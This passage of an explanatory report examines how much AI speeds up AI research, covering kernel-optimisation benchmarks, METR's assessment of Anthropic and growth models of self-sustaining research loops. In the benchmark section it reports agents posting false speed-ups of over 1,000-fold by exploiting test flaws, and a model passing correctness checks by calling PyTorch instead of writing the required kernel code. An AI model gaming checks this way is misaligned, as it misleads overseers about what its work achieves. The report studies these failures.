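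The results of Yang and colleagues look much worse. They tested six leading coding agents on the operators they had recorded at Alibaba, which ran on NVIDIA's H20 and on a chip from another, unnamed maker. They scored each kernel by how close it came to the roofline, the speed limit set by the chip's arithmetic and memory. The best agent averaged 10.7 per cent of that limit, and none matched the kernels Alibaba already used.

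### Why the results differ so much

Much of the difference comes from the baseline. The PyTorch programs in these tests define what an operator should calculate and were not designed to be fast. Shui and colleagues' kernel for reading a text was 21,078 times as fast as the PyTorch program, but FlashInfer's kernel was already 1,539 times as fast, so the new kernel was 13.7 times as fast as FlashInfer's. For writing a text, the best kernel that the guided agents found improved on FlashInfer's by only 12 per cent.

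Some operators also allowed an easy shortcut. The token-selection kernel has to pick the 2,048 most relevant tokens in each text. If a text has 2,048 tokens or fewer, the kernel can select them all without calculating their relevance. Luo and colleagues' agents added this shortcut, which skips nearly all the work in 69 of the 128 test cases. In some of these cases, the new kernel was thousands of times as fast as PyTorch, which still did the full calculation. In the other 59 cases, where at least one text was longer, it was 107 to 756 times as fast. The shortcut is useful if real texts are often short, but it would save nothing for a service that handles only long ones.

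A speed-up and a share of the hardware limit also measure different things. If a reference program runs at 0.1 per cent of the limit and an agent makes it 100 times as fast, the resulting kernel still reaches only 10 per cent of the limit. Yang and colleagues also gave more weight to operators that use more computing time, so an agent could not make up for a slow attention kernel with fast versions of minor operators.

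The agents also had different amounts of help. Yang and colleagues did not let theirs search the web, whereas the contest teams collected reference kernels and could redirect a search that was going badly. In a case study, Yang and colleagues added a longer search and a library of 298 reference kernels and 244 technical documents. One strong model's score then rose from 28 to 42 per cent of the hardware limit, and its kernels overtook Alibaba's hand-tuned ones on two attention operators. So the low scores of the plain agents are a poor guide to what a company could achieve with more effort.

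Finally, some reported speed-ups were false. A search for high scores can find flaws in the test as well as faster programs, and the scores don't distinguish between the two unless somebody fixes the test. In early runs, Luo and colleagues saw reported gains of more than 1,000-fold on the mixture-of-experts operator when the kernel had not really improved.

Correctness scores can also be misleading. One model that Yang and colleagues tested passed 84.8 per cent of the correctness checks, but only 43.8 per cent of its code was in the kernel language that the task required. It often called existing PyTorch functions instead. A very large speed-up should therefore be treated with suspicion unless it has been carefully checked. The figures above come from teams that say they guarded against such problems, but outsiders have checked only a few of the figures.

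### Recall or invention

A model could produce an excellent kernel because it had seen a similar one in its training data. That would still save engineers time, but the model would become much less useful once it had applied all the published ideas. To make faster progress than people could, AI systems would eventually have to find methods that people had not found.

In *Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts* (2026), Han, Guo and colleagues suspect that AI systems often succeed by recalling known methods, because the best ways to speed up language-model operators are public. They therefore also tested their agents on scientific calculations and matrices that are mostly zeros. The agents still made most of the 50 operations much faster on NVIDIA's RTX 4090, and sometimes matched NVIDIA's own libraries. But many of the starting programs were teaching examples or simple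 versions written by the researchers, and textbooks cover scientific calculations too. The results therefore show that agents can speed up programs outside AI, but not that they invented new methods to do so.

Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, tried to separate what a model already knows from what it learns during a search. First they asked language models to find the lowest point of an unknown mathematical function in 50 tries, and compared them with CMA-ES, a standard search method that does not use a language model. The language models won about 82% of the contests when the function had many low points, but only about 40% on problems based on physical systems, which had few good solutions. The models tended to stay close to the best point they had found so far, even when told to explore more widely.

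This may happen because a language model's parameters stay fixed during the search. Test results enter its prompt, but the way it interprets them does not change. CMA-ES starts with no information about the problem, but it adjusts its whole strategy as results come in.

Redko and colleagues then tested kernels on the A100. With each round of feedback, the models generally produced more correct kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's widely used programming language for GPUs, but fewer in TVM IR, a much rarer language. When the researchers replaced the usual large matrices with small ones, an older tuning program that uses no language model beat the agents on about 70 per cent of the kernels. Telling the models the size of the matrices made no measurable difference, because they kept choosing the same generic settings.

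These experiments suggest that current agents rely heavily on familiar code. But they used at most six attempts per kernel and did not include the strongest commercial models. AlphaEvolve runs for thousands of attempts and deliberately keeps different kinds of programs, which should reduce the narrow searching that Redko and colleagues observed.

To separate having an idea from carrying it out, *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents built on newer models 26 tasks on the B200, each with and without an expert's description of a good design. The description explained the main idea, how data should move and which features of the chip to use, but included no code. For the three strongest models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol), it raised the average speed-up over the benchmark's baseline from 1.69 to 2.49, which means their kernels ran about 47 per cent faster.

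One task involved Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which updates a large rectangular matrix five times. The direct program does two multiplications with this matrix per update, or ten in total. The expert design first combines several updates on a smaller square matrix, so it needs only four multiplications with the large one. This adds work on the small matrix but reduces the total. The design, which a human expert gave to the agents, improves the algorithm as well as the code's fit to the chip.

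Even with the descriptions, the agents also left a considerable gap in implementation. Li and colleagues had a language model grade how much of each expert design appeared in the code, and the average score over five models rose from 57 to 70 out of 100. Such scores are only a rough measure.

AI agents readily suggest standard optimisation techniques but often apply them where they cannot work, according to *KLineage* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Loading several numbers at once, for instance, requires the data to be lined up correctly in memory. Zhang and colleagues had a model take expert kernels apart one optimisation at a time and record the conditions under which each had worked. With these notes, an agent wrote kernels for the H100 and NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 that were on average 1.12 times as fast as the chipmaker's or library's reference versions. Two earlier agents reached 0.25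 and 0.54 times the reference speed. An agent given the experts' source code instead of the notes picked up individual optimisations but not how they fitted together, and its kernels were up to 105 times slower.

That first comparison favored the agent with the notes, because the notes came from the same five kernels that it had to reproduce. But the notes also helped with five new operators on the H100, where the agent with the notes wrote kernels that were 1.73 times as fast as those of the agent with the source code. Agents can evidently apply expert knowledge to new problems if somebody has extracted it in a suitable form.

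Oliaro and colleagues reached a somewhat different conclusion. In their sessions, the large gains followed questions that made the agent doubt a supposed limit or look at another part of the system, never messages that gave it new information. Perhaps the agents in several of these studies already knew most of the techniques they needed but did not think to try them. If so, an expert's design, a note about when a technique works and a well-chosen question might all help by prompting agents to try what they already know.

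AlphaEvolve provides the best evidence of invention. Its method with 48 multiplications was not in any published paper, so Gemini could not have reproduced it from its training data. Novikov and colleagues also gave AlphaEvolve more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent and improved on it in about 20 per cent.

These results still relied heavily on known techniques. For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve made 15 successive changes to a program that searches for multiplication methods, and that program then found the 48-step method. The changes included AdamW, a standard procedure for adjusting parameters, as well as random noise and a penalty that pushed the results towards whole or half numbers. Most of these techniques would be familiar to a machine-learning researcher, but the program that combined them found a method that people had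 not. Human inventors also combine existing ideas, so the line between recall and invention is not very sharp.

There is weaker evidence that agents can invent better algorithms for AI itself. Agents have improved many kernels, and some of their programs do fewer operations than the programs they replaced. But these studies do not show an agent inventing a training method that needs several times less compute, which is the kind of advance a company with a fixed stock of chips would need most. Such a method would also take much more compute to test than a kernel.

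People still played an important role in the most successful kernel projects, though they did little of the work. In Oliaro and colleagues' sessions, the agent used its tools about 71 times for every human message, and a typical message was a sentence or two. The researchers have since collected 101 general questions that an agent can ask itself. If these work as well as a person's questions, agents could do much of this tuning alone, but 72 of the 101 are still untested.

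## How much AI already speeds up AI research

A faster kernel improves one operation in one program, but researchers at an AI company also decide what to try, design experiments, wait for them to finish and work out what the results mean. AI systems help with some of this work far more than with the rest, so the speedup is usually smaller when more of the work is measured. The figures range from 52-fold on one programming exercise to roughly twofold for Anthropic as a whole.

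### Exercises and open-ended research

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. According to Anthropic's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself*, its models made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

The models clearly became much better at this kind of task, but Anthropic does not train its real models 52 times faster as a result. If the whole gain came from fitting the code to the chip, the original program used at most 1/52, or about 1.9 per cent, of the chip's peak rate. A company's main training code starts much closer to the peak, and AlphaEvolve's faster kernel shortened Gemini's training by only 1 per cent.

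The exercise also has a clear goal and a score that a computer can calculate, which most research lacks. The experiment Salvaggio described, which used unpublished NeurIPS papers, tested more open-ended work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports that agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two papers, but the original authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. Two papers are a very small sample, but the agents' speed at engineering helped little in these projects because nobody was there to stop them pursuing the wrong thing.

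OpenAI claims more for its systems. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached the level of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, the models' higher scores on exercises have not yet made them much better at the company's actual research. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's target date for a full AI researcher is March 2028.

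In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate.

The share of the work that Claude does is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. If the 26 per cent once took 26 per cent of everybody's time, and Claude now does it instantly but helps with nothing else, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. A larger speed-up would have to come from Claude's help with work that people still lead.

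### Trials with software developers

The most direct way to measure that help is to time people working with and without AI. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. METR (2025) found that tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI, although they believed it was making them faster. METR also found that the code AI agents wrote that year often passed automatic tests but rarely passed manual review, so a person still had to work on it.

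Those tools are long out of date, but the developers' mistake still matters because much of the later evidence is people's estimates of their own productivity.

METR ran a second study with newer tools and reported results for two groups in its February 2026 update. The last column of this table converts the change in time into a speed.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed compared with no AI |
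|---|---|---|---|
| First study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84× |
| Some of the same developers, later study | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22× |
| New developers, later study | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04× |

Both of the later intervals include zero effect. METR still believes that AI probably sped these developers up, and that the true gain could be much larger than the measured one, because the trial needed people willing to do some of their tasks without AI. Developers who gain the most from AI have the most reason not to join, and those who do join may hold back the tasks where they most want its help.

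A trial can miss most of AI's effect if developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25 per cent. If developers hold back nine in ten of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will find a saving of less than 5 per cent. METR therefore calls its new data very weak evidence about the size of the gain. The problem will probably get worse as more developers depend on AI.

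Surveys avoid this problem but have the earlier one. In METR's survey of May 2026, technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. They expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027.

Respondents' memories of early 2025 fit poorly with the trial, in which AI slowed people down at about that time. However, the trial involved different people and measured time instead of value. METR's staff, who knew about the trial, gave lower answers than any other group. METR also did a preliminary review of some respondents' public work and thought the highest estimates were plausibly too high.

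### What eight times as much code implies

In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic added eight times as many lines of code a day to the company's shared programs as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Thomas Kwa of METR concluded from the figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output (Kwa, 2026). The argument depends on how coding combines with the rest of the job.

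Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and code is useful only in fixed proportion to the thinking and experimenting that go with it. If coding became instant, they would have twice as much time for everything else and could use only twice as much code. They actually merged eight times as much, so either much of it was useless or extra code is worth something even when the other work does not keep up.

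A standard formula for the second possibility is:

research output = √(code × other work)

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If code could replace the other work entirely, researchers would spend all their time coding, twice as much as before. Coding only four times as fast would then produce eight times as much code, and output would rise fourfold. The gain stays between twofold and fourfold for cases ranging from code and other work being needed in nearly fixed proportions to code replacing the other work completely.

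These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If coding used to take only a third of the time, the usual version of the formula gives a gain of 2, the cube root of 8. If half of the new lines are also padding, useful code has risen only fourfold, and the gain is about 1.6.

Kwa assumes that a line of code today is as good and as concise as one written before 2025, which is doubtful when AI systems write most of the lines. A reader of Kwa's note pointed out that Kwa also assumes researchers divide their time optimally, which roughly means that they write no wasted code. But people have less reason to avoid writing low-value code when it takes very little effort to produce. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

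An eightfold rise in useful code would be hard to explain unless researchers were getting considerably more done, but this argument can't show how much of the code is useful.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

If researchers worked four times as fast but had the same chips for their experiments, AI progress would speed up by less than four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026) gives a best guess of 1.75 times for that case. It also estimates, with low confidence, that AI had made Anthropic's employees only about 1.55 times as fast overall, and 1.75 times as fast at research engineering.

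Making people four times as fast means doubling their speed twice. If each doubling has the same effect, the Redwood guess implies that each one makes progress √1.75, or about 1.32, times as fast. The table applies this to the other estimates.

| Estimate | Speed of people's work | Implied speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's own guess for April 2026 | 1.55× | 1.2× |
| Eightfold code, if coding took half the time | 2.8× | 1.5× |
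| Redwood Research's hypothetical case | 4× | 1.75× |
| What Anthropic's staff told METR in October 2026 | 12× | 2.7× |

The first row agrees with what Ryan Greenblatt expected for 2026, a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI systems improving AI systems.)

The last row is the least reliable. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the informal polls behind it very weak evidence, partly because staff answered with little effort. Staff had also reported about half that gain a few months before, when they were using an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.

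By the same conversion, AI progress would double only if people worked five to six times as fast. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Either the company's researchers were working much faster by October than Redwood Research had estimated in April, or the conversion underestimates the effect of faster work, or something besides faster researchers also contributed.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

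METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November. Before seeing the internal evidence, METR would have been surprised by a large acceleration. New improvements tend to get harder to find, and progress had depended on growing compute, so METR thought a large acceleration would probably require some other input to grow a lot.

Anthropic gave METR data that outsiders rarely see: unreleased models' scores, training compute, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, lines of code, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff members. It worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data and did some of the analysis. Anthropic refused a few requests, and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics.

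The 1.9-fold rise in the growth of benchmark scores is measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, Anthropic made about as much progress in the last year as in the two years before it.

Overall, METR judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.8 because it also reflects doubts about what the index measures. Most METR staff on the project came to agree, but some disagreements remained.

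One reason for doubt is that the judgement covers only well-specified tasks, the kind that a program or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani contrast these with "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. AI systems may be improving more slowly at messy tasks, which make up much of research.

The earlier rate is also in doubt, because METR lists reasons why Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal rate was a quarter higher than the one METR measured, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.5.

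The estimates could also be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, so an average over the whole year may understate the current pace. The index has also sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

METR's figure depends heavily on models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that these models are code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's technical report on that model, gave an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

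Mowshowitz notes that the public models' results alone could also be explained by a single jump in capabilities with Claude Mythos and improvement at the old rate otherwise. A single jump would raise the average pace for the year without changing the pace afterwards. The unreleased models' scores are evidence against this explanation because they kept rising faster than the old trend, but nobody outside the company can test those models to confirm the scores.

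### Why METR gives AI most of the credit

Faster progress after October 2025 could have had causes other than AI. When benchmark scores jumped in the spring of 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that the jump might be chance, or that Anthropic might have caught up after lagging on the index. Todd also suspected an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it might be about five times as large. A company cannot keep making increases of that size, so if compute caused the faster pace, it would not have lasted.

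METR is confident that training compute does not explain the acceleration. Compute could explain it only if Anthropic's training runs had grown faster after October 2025 than before. Steady growth, even at fourfold a year, would have added equally to the rate of progress before and after that date. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute, so it could check directly whether growth had changed.

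That conclusion applies only to training. Faster growth in experiment compute could also have helped researchers by letting them test more ideas. METR's summary mentions experiment compute only as a possible limit on future progress, so it doesn't show how much experiment compute contributed to the past year's gains.

Reasoning models, a human invention, could also have sped up progress. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared several ways of describing AI progress since 2023. Progress had accelerated on three of its four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time), and an index of mathematics tests. On these three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other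 models.

This could account for some of the change at Anthropic. The company released its first reasoning model in February 2025, in the middle of METR's comparison period. METR therefore compared a year of reasoning models with a period that included both reasoning and non-reasoning models, which could make progress look faster even if AI gave researchers no extra help.

METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, but thinks AI's contribution has grown since then. Infobae reports an estimate that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, a figure METR regards as very uncertain. METR considers the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. It also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

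If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without that contribution would have been 1.2 times the earlier one. The research speed-up from AI is then 2/1.2, or about 1.7, rather than 2. The true figure would be slightly higher, because researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period.

Anthropic's own estimates are close to METR's doubling. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more. Part of the small gap arises because METR compared Anthropic's present with Anthropic's past.

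The difference could still matter for safety policy. Anthropic has used a twofold speed-up as its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", one of the points at which it considers automated research a serious risk. Ajeya Cotra of METR reads the assessment as showing that the company has already crossed that threshold. If the threshold means twice the pace without AI, the central estimate of 1.7 falls a little short, but it is far too uncertain to rule out that Anthropic has crossed it.

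In a May 2026 review, METR judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. It criticised the sample size, coarse questions and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had partly relied on. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. The November findings describe such a case, since people still lead most of the research and most of the gain comes from AI that assists them.

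### What outsiders cannot check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything that was not already public. The redacted version shows that the scores rose, including those of unreleased models, but it omits most of what persuaded METR that AI was the main cause. Mowshowitz notes that it also omits the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

METR was allowed to publish its overall conclusions and to say how much they relied on hidden evidence. It acknowledges that the public has to depend on its judgement more than is ideal. For instance, readers cannot recalculate the 80 per cent figure themselves.

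Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

Full publication would not have settled everything, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. METR changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information.

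Both organisations also have a stake in the results. The data Anthropic chose to share could be biased in either direction, because it had a reason to look fast while preparing to sell shares to the public and a reason to look slow because of its safety commitments. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on AI companies for access to their models and data.

McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though the amount was hard to state exactly. He also noted METR's view that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training models. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

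## When a research loop sustains itself

If AI systems double a company's pace of research, the pace could stay at the new level, fade as good ideas get scarcer, or keep rising because each better model does more of the research. The acceleration counts as self-sustaining only if the pace keeps rising while human labour and compute stay fixed. Economists can distinguish these outcomes with a short formula from the economics of growth, but they have only rough estimates of its inputs.

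### The Jones model

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research effort turns into better technology. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. One common form is:

rate of improvement = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and L is research labour, the number of people or AI systems doing research. The rate of improvement is how much A rises in a given time.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster algorithms improve when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve algorithms twice as fast. λ is probably lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 41 per cent.

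The exponent β (beta) describes diminishing returns, and its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = L^λ / A^β

If β were zero, a fixed group of researchers would improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is above zero, that percentage falls as efficiency rises, because the researchers have already found the easier ideas. With β at 0.5, the percentage halves by the time efficiency has quadrupled.

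To keep the growth rate steady, a company has to raise L^λ as fast as A^β rises. Each doubling of its research effort then supports λ/β doublings of efficiency. This ratio is r, the returns to research. (When effort grows steadily, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so either can serve as the measure.)

Diminishing returns are common. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors, in which steady progress has needed ever more research. But ideas can get harder to find while r stays high. The number of researchers needed to double transistor density has risen 18-fold since the early 1970s, which is a little over four doublings of effort. Density doubled about 20 times in that period, so r was close to 5.

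Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to run a model, the chips can run twice as many copies, so L grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L gives:

growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A only if λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant, and if r is below 1, it falls even though AI does all the work.

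This step assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run models as quickly as they reduce the compute needed to train them. Forethought estimates that both kinds of efficiency have doubled about every six months. The step also counts only the number of AI researchers. New models may also be cleverer, which would strengthen the loop, but nobody has a good way to convert cleverness into a number of researchers.

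### Ten doublings

Ten doublings make algorithms 1,024 times as efficient. In this example, the first doubling takes six months, and each later one takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it.

| λ | β | r | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 11 months | 84 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 months | 45 months |
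| 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 | 8 days | 20 months |

When r is just above 1, growth accelerates too slowly to count as an explosion. At an r of 1.2, the second doubling takes 5.6 months and the third 5.2, and ten doublings take only a quarter less time than they would at constant growth. Growth accelerates whenever r is above 1, but how quickly depends on the difference between λ and β. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.25, r is still 1.2, but ten doublings take 52 months.

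Early on, a loop that will fade looks much like one that will accelerate. The first three doublings take 19 months when r is 0.8 and 17 months when it is 1.2. Estimates of recent algorithmic progress differ by far more than that two-month gap, so outsiders would probably need years to tell the two apart.

A fading loop can also be very fast at first. Forethought expects that a company able to automate its research could soon run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. If research labour rose a hundredfold and λ were 0.4, the pace would jump by a factor of 100^0.4, or about 6.3. Ten doublings at an r of 0.8 would then take about 13 months instead of 84. (This ignores the chips that experiments need.)

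When r is above 1, the formula also implies something impossible, an infinite number of doublings in a finite time. Each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, so all of them would fit into about 90 months at an r of 1.2, or 20.5 months at an r of 3. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, because the time for one trip round the loop would have to fall rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a new model always took three months, efficiency could still double in one round, rise fourfold in the next and 16-fold in the one after that. This is faster than exponential growth, but efficiency would still be finite at any given date.

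### Estimates of the returns

If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles per year divided by the number of times research effort doubles per year. For software, people usually cite a 2024 survey of estimation methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, and a 2025 Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both found that software progress would not accelerate with a fixed number of researchers and no other feedback. That means β is above zero, but r could still be above or below 1.

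Eth and Davidson think it probably is. They collected estimates of how long efficiency had taken to double in different parts of AI: about 15 months for running image-recognition models, 4 to 6 months for training translation models, 4 months for the board game Go and 25 days for the video game Dota. For language models, the estimates were 8 months for training and about 3.6 months for the cost of running a model. The 8 months leaves out gains made after the main training, while the 3.6 months includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, so they settled on about 6 months for both. They measured effort by the number of human researchers in the field and found that efficiency had probably grown faster than effort.

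Their conclusion is sensitive to both inputs. The table shows the value of r for different rates of algorithmic progress if effort grew two- to threefold a year, as staff numbers at the leading companies did.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2×, the low end of Epoch AI's range | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3×, the usual low estimate | 1.6 | 1.0 |
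| 4×, Forethought's six-month doubling | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10×, Epoch AI's best guess | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Most of these values are above 1, but they are calculated as if staff were the only kind of effort. Companies have also been adding chips for experiments, and the benefit of those chips raises the estimated return to staff. Estimates that count published papers instead of staff also tend to be above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, but their ranges are wide enough that values below 1 remain possible.

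Paper counts are also an imperfect measure of research effort, because language models use many ideas from other fields. The "residual connections" in transformers, for example, came from work on images. Counting only language papers leaves out that effort, but counting all AI papers includes much work that never helped language models. Counting only the staff of AI companies leaves out universities. If university research has grown more slowly than company research, total effort has grown more slowly than the company figures suggest, and the true r is higher. Researchers also usually have only an average rate of progress for a period, so they have to assume that efficiency grew steadily within it.

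The formula itself has problems that better data would not fix. Jones designed it for whole economies, where the number of researchers and their output grow by a few per cent a year. An automated company might multiply its research labour a thousandfold in a few years, and nobody has observed a research field growing that fast. Taken literally, the formula also implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in an afternoon. In practice, experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

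Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have fitted another economic model to AI research. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that they found each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out. If they measure progress in points on an index such as the ECI, we would expect each point to take more resources than the last even with a high r, because each one requires multiplying effective compute by a roughly constant factor.

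The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues the opposite. He compares AI research with mathematics, where AI systems took a few years to go from failing at simple addition to solving famous problems. He attributes much of this progress to persistence, which let them find many fairly easy results that people had missed. If AI research has a similar backlog of easy results, returns could be high for a while even if they are low later.

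### What extra copies are worth

The loop also depends on how much a company gains from running more copies of the same model. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that the gain is much smaller than most models of the loop assume. Many agents in parallel can get through a long list of problems quickly, but in the experiments he reviews they do little to help solve harder ones, and the benefit may stop growing. In the Jones model, that would mean λ falls as L rises. A loop could then start with r above 1 and fade once the company had more copies than it could use well.

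Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a METR experiment, in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people also compete to train quickly. Contributors estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply than people did, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while people still made progress at that point. The agents' results come from a single run, so the exact level means little.

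Both findings are about adding copies of an existing model. In a working loop the model also improves, and a better model might find ideas that its predecessor would have missed no matter how long it searched. The loop therefore depends on how much a more capable model adds to research. The simple version of the Jones model leaves out this effect.

### Strength as a product

Cunningham and colleagues put that quantity into the model. In their version, people can still do part of the research. A better algorithm makes the AI more capable, and the more capable AI adds to research effort, which improves the algorithms further.

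They describe each step by an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. In the Jones formula, the rate of improvement changes by (1 − β) per cent directly. It also rises through the better AI, by λ × e₁ × e₂ per cent. Here e₁ is the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency, and e₂ is the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability. Growth accelerates if the total is more than 1 per cent:

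(1 − β) + λ × e₁ × e₂ > 1

Subtracting (1 − β) from both sides and then dividing by β gives:

r × e₁ × e₂ > 1

If AI does all the research and research labour grows in proportion to efficiency, e₁ × e₂ equals 1, so the condition is again that r exceeds 1. If AI only assists people, e₁ × e₂ is probably smaller, so r has to be larger. Because the three factors multiply, a very low value for any one of them can stop the loop from sustaining itself.

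The condition describes a single moment, and the elasticities can change. For example, if AI can improve only the part of training that uses half the compute, Amdahl's law limits the total gain to a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think AI might accelerate at tasks that software can check, such as optimising code, without improving as quickly at the broader work that most of the economy needs.

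Other loops could add to this one. More efficient models let a company run more AI researchers, which can work on making models even cheaper to run. The company can also earn more money from a more capable model and use it to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that such loops together can produce acceleration even when none would alone. However, a loop that needs more chips would not show that software can accelerate by itself.

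### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues put numbers into the condition using the ECI as their measure of capability. They estimate e₁ from the relation between models' scores and their training compute, assuming that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equal increase in compute, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They set r to 1 because they take both algorithmic efficiency and research effort to have tripled every year.

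They have almost no direct evidence for the remaining factor, so they calculate how large it would have to be. The loop sustains itself if one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent. At 15 per cent per point, the 4.5 points gained from a doubling of efficiency roughly double research effort. With an r of 1, that is just enough to produce the next doubling in the same time. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

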